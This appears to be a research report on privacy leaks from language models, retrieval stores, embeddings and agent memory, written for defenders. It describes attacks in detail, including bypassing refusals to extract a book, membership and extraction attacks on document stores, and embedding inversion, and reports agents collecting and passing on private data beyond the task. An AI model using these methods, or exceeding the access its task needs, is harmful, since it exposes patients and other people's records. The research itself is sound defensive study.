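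If a model produces a passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts, an attacker could expect to get 12.3% of the book word for word.

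Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and an attacker could generate it within a realistic budget. Besides repeated sampling, they mention another decoding procedure that reaches some improbable passages with about as much computation as 20 samples. An attacker who can read token probabilities can check a guess without sampling, as in membership inference.

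### Contact details: near zero, or hundreds of addresses

Personal details don't fit the 50-token rule well. A phone number takes only a few tokens, but a model is very unlikely to produce a particular ten-digit number by chance if the prompt gives no hint of it. An email address may be longer and still be easy to guess from the owner's name and employer.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that earlier studies mistook such guesses for memorization. They measure how much of the answer the prompt gives away:

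cue = length of the longest string shared by prompt and target / length of the target

If the prompt contains a fax number with the same first eight digits as the ten-digit phone number, the cue is 0.8.

The researchers tested three versions of mGPT, an older multilingual model, in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each detail in the training data, the largest version, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average cue score was 0.90 for the recovered addresses and 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Recovery was close to zero among prompts with a cue score below 0.5. When the prompt gave only a person's name, about 80% of the addresses that the models got right were at Gmail, and most followed an obvious pattern such as first name, dot, last name.

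The researchers also asked the models for lists of addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, about 0.3% of the candidates it generated. Luo and colleagues call this negligible. The share is small, but more than 2,000 real phone numbers still matter. Some may be lucky guesses, since the model wrote hundreds of thousands of numbers in familiar formats. Counting the real phone numbers it produced that were not in the training data would show how much of the result is due to luck.

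Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, got a very different result with the Enron emails, about half a million messages from a bankrupt energy company. A version of these emails is in the Pile, the dataset used to train GPT-J. The researchers gave GPT-J 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header, with lines such as "From:" and "To:" left empty. Over three runs, the model produced an average of 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in its training data.

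They checked every address against the data. GPT-J wrote nearly 5,000 different email-like strings per run, but only 7.5% were real Enron addresses. For a smaller model with a different set of prompts, 27 out of 1,632 were real. Counting every email-like string would have exaggerated the leak many times over.

A third study, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026), tested the Pythia models, which were also trained on the Pile. The team checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on a network) by hand, then prompted the models with up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. Pythia 6.9B reproduced 13.6% of these items exactly, with rates of about 20% for email addresses, 14% for IP addresses and 3% to 5% for phone numbers. Even the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%.

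### Why the results differ

Neither age nor size explains the disagreement. All these models are several years old, and the largest mGPT has about twice as many parameters as GPT-J. Within the Pythia family, though, larger models produced many more real Enron addresses. With blank headers, models of 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters produced 1, 6, 88 and 263, respectively.

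The cues in the prompts explain part of the difference. Subramani and colleagues used real training text, which may well have contained the owner's name or a similar number, and their main results include no comparison with unseen details. Some of the 13.6% could therefore be correct guesses. But a blank header contains no name, so Luo's objection to cues in the prompt doesn't apply to the Enron result. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that a model could build some addresses from the company's usual pattern, such as first.last@enron.com. It couldn't build the Enron phone numbers that way, and GPT-J produced 76 of those per run.

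Repetition is probably the most important factor. The next table combines all of Makhlouf and colleagues' runs across seven models and three kinds of prompt.

| Times the detail occurs in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14 to about 50 | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| More than that | 26.9% | 26.3% |

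An address in an email signature appears in every message its owner sends and in every reply that quotes one of those messages. The models produced 1,843 addresses in total, of which 1,191 occurred at least 50 times. For details that occurred only a few times, the Enron study's result is close to Luo and colleagues' finding.

The type of prompt also affects how much a model reveals. A blank header looks like the start of an Enron email, so a model trained on thousands of these emails continues by writing another. When Makhlouf and colleagues used sentences that led up to an email address, GPT-J produced 114 real addresses per run, and Pythia 1.4B produced 18, compared with 263 from a blank header. Luo and colleagues' request for a list of addresses is more like these sentences than a blank header, so their test without cues may have missed details that a better prompt would have extracted.

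Translating a prompt may not make extraction harder, although rewording it usually does. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) prompted models with English training passages translated into Italian, Spanish, French and German. The models still produced some of the contact details that followed the English originals, and models with better multilingual skills recovered a larger share. Loose paraphrases worked much less well, even in English. A faithful translation usually keeps names and digits intact, so cues like those Luo and colleagues describe may account for some of these successes. Still, a clinic that tested its model only with English prompts could miss leaks in other languages.

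The studies suggest that models rarely reveal a detail that occurs once in a huge training set but often reveal one that occurs dozens of times. Fine-tuning can quickly produce that much repetition. If the clinic's software prints the patient's phone number at the top of all twenty of her notes, and the clinic trains the model on the notes three times, the model processes the number 60 times. The Enron percentages wouldn't apply exactly, but a blank copy of the clinic's note template would be an obvious prompt to test.

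These tests don't show how often current commercial models leak training data. Developers now filter personal details from some training sets, and chat training changes how models respond. Differential privacy can also reduce leaks. VaultGemma, which was trained with it, reproduced none of its training text in Google's test.

### Ordinary prompts and empty ones

An extraction attack measures what training data a model can reproduce, but not how often the model reproduces it when nobody is trying to extract it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares the two on three models with fully public training data: Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model; DFM Decoder, which continues Comma's training with mostly Danish text; and OLMo 3 32B.

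They gathered about 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and searched the entire training set for text that the outputs had copied. DFM Decoder has two training sets, one English and one Danish, so there were four pairs of model and training set. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of outputs that contained a copied string of at least 50 tokens.

| Prompt | Outputs with a long copied string |
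|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences close to the training data in topic and style | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The models copied far less when prompted with ordinary sentences than with the extraction prompts. With no prompt, they copied at least as much as with the extraction prompts in three of the four pairs of model and dataset, though the difference was large only for OLMo 3, which reached 41.4%. The exception was DFM Decoder on its English data, because it mostly wrote Danish when given no prompt.

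Without a prompt, a model starts a new document, probably with an opening that occurred often in training. Most of the long copied passages were software licences, code, web templates and formulaic notices from old newspapers, which are much less worrying than copied medical notes. But repetition doesn't explain all of the copying. When Barmina and colleagues counted only strings that occur once in the training data, Comma still copied slightly more without a prompt (6.6% of outputs) than with an extraction prompt (5.1%).

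The blank Enron header falls between these settings. It specifies the kind of document to write but not whom to mention, and it worked about as well as the opening words of real emails.

The study also found that the standard test misses most of the long strings that models copy. The test prompts a model with the start of a training document and checks whether the output matches the true continuation. The models reproduced that continuation in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, and most of the long copied strings came from other documents.

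All three are base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The clinic's assistant always has instructions and a request in its context window, so a receptionist would not encounter the empty-prompt case. Everyday sentences are closer to what a receptionist would type, but they don't include the names and record numbers.

### Books from commercial models

Commercial models have safeguards, including output filters and training to refuse certain requests. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether these safeguards prevent the extraction of whole books. In August and September 2025, they gave four models, all since superseded, the opening words of well-known books and asked them to continue.

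Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 each reproduced more than 70% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word, without the researchers trying to bypass the models' safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. After the researchers bypassed the refusals, Claude reproduced almost the entire book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% of the text or less.

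The safeguards therefore made extraction harder but did not remove the text from the weights. The result is weaker evidence about private records, because famous books are among the most repeated texts on the internet and the researchers chose titles that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorized. A patient's note would be much rarer in pre-training data, but it could be just as exposed in a model that a clinic had fine-tuned on it many times.

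### When the law treats a model as personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such data, anyone who stores or shares the model needs a legal basis for doing so, and the people concerned may be able to demand correction or erasure. If the weights are anonymous, these duties don't apply to the model itself, but they still apply to any personal data that people type into it or that it outputs.

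Under Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model. The likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost, the time they take and who has access to the model. They decide case by case, and they expect the developer to document its tests. The opinion doesn't give a number for "insignificant".

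Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the opposite view in a discussion paper in July 2024. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, but no information about any particular person. On this view, storing a model would not count as processing personal data, even if the developer had trained it illegally. The authority knew about extraction attacks but thought they could require so much effort that they need not count legally.

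The experiments support Hamburg's position for some models and contradict it for others. No one is reasonably likely to use sampling to extract a passage that has a probability of 10⁻²¹. But sending GPT-J a few thousand blank email headers is cheap and easy, and it yields hundreds of real people's addresses, which contradicts a rule that no language model contains personal data. The Board's case-by-case test is consistent with that result, but it leaves developers to prove that personal data can't be extracted, and a standard extraction test that finds nothing is weak evidence of that.

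In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of names is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. It depends on whether the holder has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. By that reasoning, the same weights might be personal data for the clinic, which has the patient list, but anonymous for an outsider who could neither extract a record nor link it to a patient. The case didn't concern AI models, so applying it to weights is an inference.

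In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics memorized in a model's weights can be copies under copyright law. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it. Whether weights contain a copy of a work is a different question from whether they contain information about an identifiable person, which is what matters in data protection law. But the court rejected the argument that a model can't contain a text because it consists only of numbers, and Hamburg's paper relies on a similar argument.

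The cautious course for the clinic is to treat its fine-tuned model as patient data from the start. The clinic knows that the notes went into training, and its staff can query the model as often as they like and could recognise a patient from a single correct sentence. To claim that the weights were anonymous, the clinic would have to show that neither its staff nor anyone else with access was likely to obtain such a sentence.

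## Attacks on document stores and agent memory in test systems

An attacker usually can't extract a sentence that occurs only once in a large model's training data, because it leaves too weak a trace. But if the sentence occurs once in the clinic's record store, a targeted request can retrieve it in full, because the search program is built to find such records and pass them to the model. The attack works even if the model has memorised nothing, as long as the search returns the record and the answer reveals something about it.

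Researchers study these attacks on systems they build or install themselves, mostly with public datasets in place of private records. The document search is rarely what makes an attack fail. In one set of tests by Makhlouf and colleagues, it returned the targeted document every time the store contained it.

### A membership test with half a document

Makhlouf and colleagues reproduced an attack called S2MIA, which tests whether a store contains a document that the attacker already has:

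1. The attacker splits the document in two. If it consists of a question and an answer, the question is one part and the answer is the other.
2. The attacker sends the first part to the system as an ordinary request.
3. The attacker measures how many word sequences the reply shares with the document, and how confidently the model wrote the reply.
4. A small classifier turns these two numbers into a verdict. The attacker trains it beforehand on documents known to be in the store and others known not to be.

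To check whether the store holds the knee patient's note, the attacker might send the note's description of her injury. A reply that then mentioned her medication in the note's wording would suggest that it does.

Makhlouf and colleagues describe an attacker who can only send queries, but step 3 of the attack also needs token probabilities, and step 4 needs labelled examples from the store.

The result depended heavily on the documents. The AUC was 0.577 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.662 on NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into Google. It was 0.858 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, and 0.895 on SQuAD, whose questions are about a given passage. A likely reason is that a model can answer many trivia questions from its training, so its replies look similar with or without the document. A patient's note contains many facts that aren't in the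 training data, which should make its presence in the store easier to detect.

The researchers also varied the size of the store, the model, the search program's embeddings and the style of the prompt. Their standard set-up appears in six of these experiments, and its AUC ranged from 0.620 to 0.690, so differences of that size may be chance. Changing the prompt style made a smaller difference, with AUCs from 0.570 to 0.624. The size of the store seems to matter more. The attack did no better than guessing with a tenth of the documents and reached 0.690 with all of them, although one would expect a larger store to hide a document better.

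A second attack masks about ten hard-to-guess words in the document and asks the system to fill them in. In tests of three old models on medical questions and answers, the AUC was above 0.99 with Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini but only 0.71 with Mistral. The search found the document in every case, so the difference came from how well each model filled in the exact words in the requested format.

### Asking twice, or asking 28 questions

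Similar documents can mislead S2MIA. If the store lacks the knee patient's note but holds five others about torn ligaments, the reply may still resemble hers. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *DCMI*, cancel out the effect of these neighbours by asking twice. The attacker first asks the system whether the text of the document is correct, then changes about 6% of the words, mostly adjectives and adverbs, to their opposites and asks again. The score is

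Pr["yes" | original text] − Pr["yes" | altered text]

If the store holds the document, the altered text contradicts it, so the second probability drops. The neighbours don't confirm or contradict such small details, so they affect both answers about equally and the subtraction removes their influence. An attacker who can't see probabilities treats the document as stored if the answer changes from yes to no.

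The study's best result was an AUC of 97.4% against Flan-T5, an old model designed for answering questions, but the attacker had token probabilities and 2,000 labelled documents, half of them from the store. With only the text of the answers, the attack was right 61% to 80% of the time across five types of retrieval system, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also installed Dify and MaxKB, two products that companies use to build such systems, and filled them with medical data. The text-only attack was right 62% and 74% of the time on these products.

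One yes-or-no answer is unreliable, and an attacker can do much better by asking about many details. In *E-MIA*, Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each document into an exam of 28 questions about its numbers, names, definitions and conditions. The questions are multiple-choice, true-or-false or fill-in-the-blank, so ordinary software can mark the answers. If the system scores above a fixed threshold, the attacker concludes that the store holds the document.

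| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the document | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S2MIA | Labelled examples from the store, token probabilities | AUC 0.58–0.90 |
| DCMI, strongest attacker | Labelled examples from the store, token probabilities | 67–84% correct across five systems |
| DCMI, weakest attacker | Text of two answers | 61–80% correct |
| E-MIA | Text of 28 answers | 97.7–99.9% correct |

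Guan and colleagues tested attacks on stores of 3,500 to 116,000 scientific and medical documents with four small models. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, E-MIA identified 82% to 99.8% of the stored documents, while S2MIA identified 29% to 46%. At a 1% false-positive rate, E-MIA detected at least 91% of stored documents, while the standard score for training data detected 3.8% of the documents that OLMo 2 had trained on once.

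The studies disagree about how well older attacks work. Makhlouf and colleagues found the masked-word attack almost perfect with strong models, but Gao and colleagues measured only 64% accuracy with the older Llama 2 on a dataset of the same name. Guan and colleagues measured AUCs from 0.68 to 0.86. The attack's success evidently depends on the model and implementation details, so a new attack's margin over this baseline is a poor guide to its strength.

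A defence that weakens one attack may fail against another. Rewording each request before the search cut the AUC of text-only DCMI from 0.75 to 0.56, because DCMI depends on a few exact words. Rewording both requests and answers lowered E-MIA's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, to 98.8%, because paraphrasing preserves details such as dates and dosages. Three programs designed to detect malicious requests let through at least 99.7% of E-MIA's exam questions, which look like ordinary reading comprehension questions.

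E-MIA's exam succeeds because the system answers detailed questions about the record. Someone without the note could therefore ask what medication the knee patient takes and learn the answer. This undermines the usual reassurance that membership tests only work for someone who already has the document.

### Extracting a whole store

An attacker may also want every record, without knowing what any of them contains. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks on one known record from attempts to recover as much of a store as possible. It found that 31 of 64 attack studies aimed at broad targets, such as unknown records or future queries, but only 2 of 56 defence studies did. These counts include attacks that plant false documents as well as those that steal private ones.

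*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction attacks under the same conditions. The document stores held patients' questions to doctors, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon articles. The models that wrote the answers included GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, both since superseded.

Each request in these attacks has one part that steers the search towards passages the attacker hasn't yet obtained and another that gets the model to repeat what the search returned. For the first part, the table gives the share of fetched passages that were new to the attacker, averaged over the four stores.

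| How the attacker steers the search | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Natural questions on related topics (IKEA) | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| New topics and continuations of leaked passages (CopyBreak) | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| Text aimed at random points among the embeddings | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| Text aimed far from passages already found (DGEA) | 60.9% | 24.0% |

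These percentages give the number of different passages as a share of all passages fetched, not of the whole store. If an attacker sends 200 requests and each fetches four passages, 60.9% means about 487 different passages, which is nearly half of a store of 1,000 but only 0.5% of a store of 100,000. When the researchers made each new request differ from the earlier ones, the figure for random points rose from 56.9% to 71.8%.

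DGEA works well only if the attacker uses the same embedding model as the target, because its text is gibberish chosen for where that model places it among the embeddings. IKEA and CopyBreak use natural language, so they work about as well when the attacker doesn't know which embedding model the target uses.

Qi and colleagues tested four defences:

- A similarity threshold discards passages that are only loosely related to the request. It helps most against gibberish. The figure for IKEA rose, probably because the threshold also lowers the total number of passages fetched, by which the measure divides.
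- A language model screens requests and rejects those that seem designed to extract documents. This stopped most attacks but not IKEA, whose requests contain no instruction to copy.
- An instruction tells the model not to reveal raw or private text. This reduced copying in most attacks, again with IKEA as the exception.
- The model summarises the retrieved passages instead of repeating them. On Vietnamese medical questions, this cut the overlap between answers and retrieved text from 99% to 13% for DGEA. On Chinese ones, it fell from 53% to 21%.

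A similarity threshold of 0.5 or above, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match, stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also made the system miss more and more of the passages that honest users needed. Summaries lose exact wording, which matters if a doctor asks for a dosage. None of the four defenses has a proof like the one behind differentially private retrieval.

IKEA copies almost nothing word for word, so it scores low on measures of copying, but a paraphrase of a patient's diagnosis reveals as much as the original sentence. Using a better model may not prevent leaks. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini repeated more of the retrieved text than the smaller open models did, because they follow instructions, including the attacker's, more reliably.

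A defence against one attack can make another easier. Gao and colleagues reduced the DCMI attack to near guessing (an AUC of 0.52) by converting retrieved documents into short statements of the form "patient – takes – drug" before the model read them. Qi and colleagues found that a store indexed in this form leaked more private information per token, because the conversion removes the harmless text around the facts.

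### Recovering text from a search index

An intruder who copies the search index can try to recover the documents' text without querying the model. The index holds an embedding of each passage, which is a list of about 1,000 numbers. The embedding has to preserve the passage's meaning for the search to work, and that is often enough to reconstruct the wording.

The best-known method, Vec2Text, uses a trained model to guess the text and then repeatedly correct the guess. After each guess, the attacker computes its embedding, and the model compares that embedding with the stolen one and revises the text. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) credits this approach with overcoming the limits of earlier methods, which tried to reconstruct the text in one go.

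Current commercial embeddings are vulnerable when the text is short. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted Vec2Text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on passages of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization and spacing, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly. Notes in an agent's memory are about this long. For example, "Patient takes sertraline for depression, prefers morning visits." has 64 characters. The test texts weren't patient records, and whole pages are probably much harder to recover exactly, but a reconstruction with one wrong word could still reveal the diagnosis.

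According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every known reconstruction method needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts paired with their embeddings. If the clinic uses a commercial embedding service, the intruder can easily get access to the model by opening an account with the same service.

One proposed protection multiplies every embedding by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each embedding to length 1. Rescaling wouldn't undo the secret random matrix in Yao, Rabbani and Li's system, because the matrix also changes the direction of the embeddings. But an attacker with enough leaked pairs might be able to estimate the matrix, since other attacks already learn a similar conversion between two embedding models. It is safest to assume that anyone who has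 the index can recover the text, so the index needs the same access rules as the records.

### Memory that several users share

Agent memory is usually a document store that the agent fills itself. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an attack in which an ordinary user sends requests that lead the agent to retrieve its stored records and include them in its output. The tested agents saved all users' past requests in one memory, so the attacker could recover other users' records. For example, if receptionists at a clinic shared such an agent, one could obtain what a colleague had asked about a patient.

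The same paper acknowledges that keeping a separate memory for each user and session would limit the attack. MEXTRA therefore provides strong evidence against sharing memory between users, but little evidence about agents that already keep each user's memory separate.

How much an attacker can obtain also depends on what the agent stores. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted random codes in 500 chat histories and then tried to get an agent to reveal them. They compared a memory that stored the user's original messages with memories that stored key facts or one-sentence summaries.

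| Stored in memory | Gemma 3 12B: codes revealed | Gemma: personal questions answered | GPT-4o-mini: codes revealed | GPT-4o-mini: personal questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 73% | 57% | 70% | 59% |
| Key facts | 29% | 52% | 28% | 54% |
| One-sentence summaries | 27% | 50% | 2% | 52% |

Storing key facts cuts the leak of planted codes by about 60% and lowers useful recall by only five percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that these codes are less realistic than the facts people want to protect. The benefit could be much smaller for the knee patient, because summaries tend to leave out random codes, but a summary of her sessions would probably mention her depression.

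Retrieving more original messages helped both the user and the attacker. When the agent retrieved six message chunks instead of one, Gemma answered 66% of personal questions, up from 46%, and revealed about 90% of the codes, up from 47%.

### What remains after deletion

If the knee patient asks the clinic to forget her diagnosis, deleting the original note may not be enough, because the agent may have copied the diagnosis into a summary. Chen and colleagues tested this in 50 of the chat histories by applying several kinds of deletion and then repeating the extraction attempts. The table gives the share of codes they still recovered from Gemma.

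| What the system deletes | Original messages only in memory | Key facts in memory | One-sentence summaries in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 21% | 19% |
| The original | 0% | 21% | 19% |
| The original and every summary of it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original made no difference once a summary existed. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned text, deleting the summary, or replacing the code with a marker each brought the rate to zero. The pattern was the same with GPT-4o-mini.

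Even a result of zero may be too optimistic, because the researchers attacked the agent by asking it questions and didn't look for traces in embeddings or caches. In the simplest kind of deletion, the system removed the original text but didn't recompute its embedding. An intruder with the index might be able to reconstruct the deleted text from the old embedding.

Many agents don't even delete the original. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested how memory systems respond when a user asks for deletion in conversation, using recent models including GPT-5.6-Luna. In most memory systems, the request changed nothing. Mem0, a widely used memory system, scored 8.5 for carrying out such requests, and its failed answers usually repeated the details the user had asked it to forget. LightMem, which scored 17.9, can't act on the request during the conversation because it merges and updates notes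 offline.

A simple retrieval memory has no way to delete, so it stores a request to forget something as another message. If a patient writes "please forget that I have depression", the memory then holds one more record of her depression. Other systems deleted or refused far more than the user had asked. The hardest requests covered a topic or a period of time, because the relevant facts were spread across many notes.

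*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot revealed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

### Does retrieval protect the training data?

Retrieval may make a model less likely to repeat its training data. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked retrieval systems and found that the systems leaked their private documents, but their models leaked less of their training data. According to *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers also tried putting 50 tokens of random noise before the prompt as a control. The noise reduced training-data leakage too, but far less than real passages did, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the effect.

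Later attacks on stores have confirmed the first half. Earlier experiments from 2023, cited in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), also support it. In those experiments, adding a private store to a different type of retrieval model increased leakage from the store.

There is less evidence for the second half of the claim. The best indirect support comes from tests of Comma, DFM Decoder and OLMo 3, in which the models seldom copied training text when prompted with everyday sentences. Retrieved passages probably work the same way, by giving the model something else to continue. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) examines this in longer conversations by comparing models with and without retrieval.

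The protection would be fragile in any case, because the training data stays in the weights. If retrieval uses a similarity threshold, an unusual request may return no passages. An attacker could then choose requests that match nothing in the store, so that the model answers without any retrieved text. Retrieval might make the clinic's assistant less likely to recite an old note, but only while it puts the patient's current record in the context window.

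The two levels can interact in other ways. If the clinic had fine-tuned its model on the same notes it keeps in the store, the model might pass an E-MIA exam on a note that had since been removed. The attacker would wrongly conclude that the note was still in the store, though the answers would reveal just as much. Training can also weaken the store's defences. Tran and colleagues cite an attack in which someone tampers with the fine-tuning data so that a secret trigger later makes the model output its retrieved documents. The attack succeeded up to 94% of the time.

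### What per-user permissions would change

S2MIA, DCMI, E-MIA and the six extraction attacks all assume that the system searches the whole store for the attacker's requests. If the clinic's system checked permissions before searching, these membership tests could do no better than guessing on records the attacker isn't allowed to read, and extraction would yield only records the attacker is already allowed to read.

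That protects the patient more from strangers than from staff. A receptionist who may look up any patient's phone number could use an extraction attack to collect all of them, and so could anyone who stole the receptionist's password. Permissions limit which records a person may read, but not how quickly. A limit on requests would slow such bulk collection, but it would do less against E-MIA, which needs only 28 questions for a document.

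Permissions also protect only the access route they cover. Someone who steals the index can reconstruct short texts from it without sending the assistant any requests.

Giving each user a separate long-term memory leaves a similar gap. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) examines agents that rely mainly on this protection. In its scenarios, the attack starts inside the victim's own session, where the agent is allowed to read the victim's memory. Isolation doesn't stop the attack because the agent never crosses into another user's memory. Whether the notes leak then depends on where the agent is allowed to send them.

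## Simulated tasks that track what agents collect, pass on and reveal

An agent can send private data to the wrong place even when nobody attacks it, as the booking assistant did with the knee patient's record. Researchers estimate how often this happens by simulating ordinary tasks, such as booking an appointment, with invented users and records and mock tools that return those records. They decide beforehand which private facts the task requires. After the run, they search each channel for any other private fact, either by matching text or by using a second language model as a judge.

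### The same secret with and without a tool

Evertz and colleagues' comparison of models with and without a tool does include an attacker. They put a secret four-digit key in the operator's instructions and tried 14 kinds of attack, 100 times each. Llama 3.1 8B revealed the key in 14.6% of attempts and Llama 3.1 70B in 22.4%. When asked harmless questions instead, such as whether they liked pineapple on pizza, neither model revealed it.

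They then moved the key into a single tool, such as a calendar or a file store, so that the model had to fetch it before revealing it. Leak rates rose to 20.3% for the 8B model and 63.0% for the 70B model. The larger model may have leaked more because it was better at using the tool. But the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B leaked the key in 50.0% of attempts, so skill with tools can't be the whole explanation.

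Evertz and colleagues conclude that tools can increase leakage even without an attacker. The experiment doesn't support that, because every attempt with a tool included an attack. The key also moved from the operator's instructions into the tool's data, so the comparison changed two things at once. All the models tested have long been superseded. The result is still a good reason not to judge an agent by a test of its underlying model on its own.

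### Collecting more than the task needs

A leak that involves no attacker often begins when the agent reads data it doesn't need. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured this in *PrivacyPeek* with 1,182 invented cases from 16 fields of work, including healthcare and finance. Before testing any model, they set a minimum scope for each case, limited to the items the agent needed to complete the task correctly.

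In one hospital case, a user asks for two of a patient's blood test results. The agent can query the database with a list of fields, which returns only those results, or with an asterisk, which returns the whole record, including the patient's national identity number and home address. In other cases, the unneeded data is in an unrelated file in the same folder, in old records when the task concerns today, or in a document with a warning in its name. The researchers count over-collection whenever an item from outside the task's scope appears in a tool's results. Software can check this by matching text, without a judge.

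All ten agents over-collected. The table shows six of them, and newer models have since replaced all six.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cases with unneeded private data collected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% |

Agents that completed more tasks generally collected more unneeded data. GPT-5.1 was an encouraging exception. It completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with less than half the over-collection.

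To test whether the extra data could leak later, Zhang and colleagues switched off the tools after each task and asked the agent about the protected fact. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed it in 57.5% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 25.4%. On average, agents disclosed the fact without having visibly collected it in 13% of cases, perhaps by inferring or guessing it, so this test can't show where a disclosed fact came from. It is also a stress test, since few users would ask such a pointed question. But even GPT-5.1, the best of the stronger agents at withholding the fact, kept it out of both its answers in only 18.5% of the cases where it had over-collected.

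The researchers also report that labels such as "confidential" inside the data often failed to prevent disclosure and sometimes seemed to encourage it. They compared 44 labelled cases with different, unlabelled ones, so the cases themselves may explain the difference in disclosure.

### Passing a fact to a tool that doesn't need it

An agent may need a private fact for one step of a task but not for the next. In *ToolPrivacyBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on 2,150 multi-step workflows. They invented 1,150 of these and adapted the other 1,000 from existing tests of tool use. For every private fact and every tool, they marked whether the tool needed the fact. The agents worked with mock business systems that logged what they received, so the scores don't depend on the agents' own reports of what they sent.

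The main measure is an over-disclosure rate:

rate = forbidden facts the agent sent / forbidden facts it could have sent

The researchers count both numbers over all the tool calls in a run. Their sample hospital workflow has seven private facts and five tools, which makes 35 pairs of fact and tool, 15 allowed and 20 forbidden. Suppose an agent handles registration, payment, the prescription and the patient's notification perfectly, but then writes a closing note to staff that includes the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and card digits. If it calls each tool once, that note accounts for five of the 20 forbidden pairs, a rate of 25%, which is in the range that real models scored.

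The next table covers the invented workflows. The task score combines the outcome, the steps completed and whether each tool received the facts it needed.

| Model | Task score (out of 100) | Over-disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.5 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.8 | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.9 | 18.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 92.2 | 21.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 97.4 | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2 | 26.7% |
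| Qwen3.6-plus | 97.7 | 27.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.7 | 27.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 92.3 | 28.6% |

The rates were lower on the adapted workflows, ranging from 10.2% for GPT-5.5 to 18.8% for GLM 5.1, but the agents also completed less of the work.

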